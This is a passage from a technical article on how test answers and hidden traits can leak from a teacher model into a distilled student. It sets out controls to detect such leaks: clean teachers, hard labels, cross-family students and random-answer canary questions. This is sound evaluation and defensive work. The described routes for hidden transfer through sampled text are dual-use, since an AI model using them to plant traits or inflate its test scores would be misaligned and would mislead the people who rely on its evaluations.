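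The decline in accuracy after self-distillation is well documented, but it is weaker evidence of leaked answers because a loss of hesitation could explain it equally well. To investigate which is responsible, a developer can compare accuracy on the training questions with accuracy on similar new ones. Memorized answers would raise accuracy on the training questions but not on the new ones, where it might even fall. A loss of hesitation would probably lower accuracy on both.

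### Controls for training data

Reading the data can reveal a stated answer and sometimes the faint traces in phantom transfer. It can't reveal information hidden in probabilities, the choice of numbers or the selection of examples. The alternative is to change the teacher, the student or the questions rather than the data.

A clean teacher gives the plainest comparison. The developer trains two teachers that differ only in whether they saw the test, and then trains a student on each one's outputs:

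leaked gain = score with the exposed teacher − score with the clean teacher

This method works whatever route the answers take, so nobody has to identify the route. It requires knowing what the teacher trained on, so Mansurov and colleagues recommend teachers with published training data. With a commercial teacher, the nearest substitute is a test on questions written after the teacher was trained.

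Hard labels reduce the hidden information that can pass from teacher to student because they remove the small probabilities that the random-label experiments depended on. Some can still pass, since the owl preference and letter counting both transferred through sampled text.

Using a student from another model family removes most of the hidden information that works only between copies of the same model. The student has to train on text, because different models divide text into different tokens and their probabilities don't line up. This test has the same limits as using a second reader for a prefix. An answer in plain words would still get through, and a student that gains nothing may be bad at the task. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student from another family reached 80.9% after direct training on letter counting, so it was able to learn the skill.

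For self-distillation, the easiest control is to give the teacher an unrelated solution, a false answer or nothing. Any gain that remains did not come from the correct solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* recommends this comparison for every new method, and also recommends repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family, because Qwen models' scores can rise even with random rewards.

Questions with random answers provide the most certain test for leaked answers. Suppose a developer invents 400 four-option questions, picks the correct options at random, and adds the questions and answers to the teacher's training data but not to the student's. Understanding doesn't help with these questions, so a student that has received no leaked answers scores about 25%, give or take 2 points. If the student scores 35%, answers have leaked. A student that knows about 13% of the answers and guesses the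 rest would be expected to get that score.

A developer can use the same items to test a filter. If the score falls back to 25% after filtering, the filter has stopped this leak, but if it stays at 35%, the filter has missed it, even if the text looks clean. The developer must be able to train the teacher or at least put the items in its input. The result applies only to that combination of teacher, student and training method, so a switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA would require a new test.
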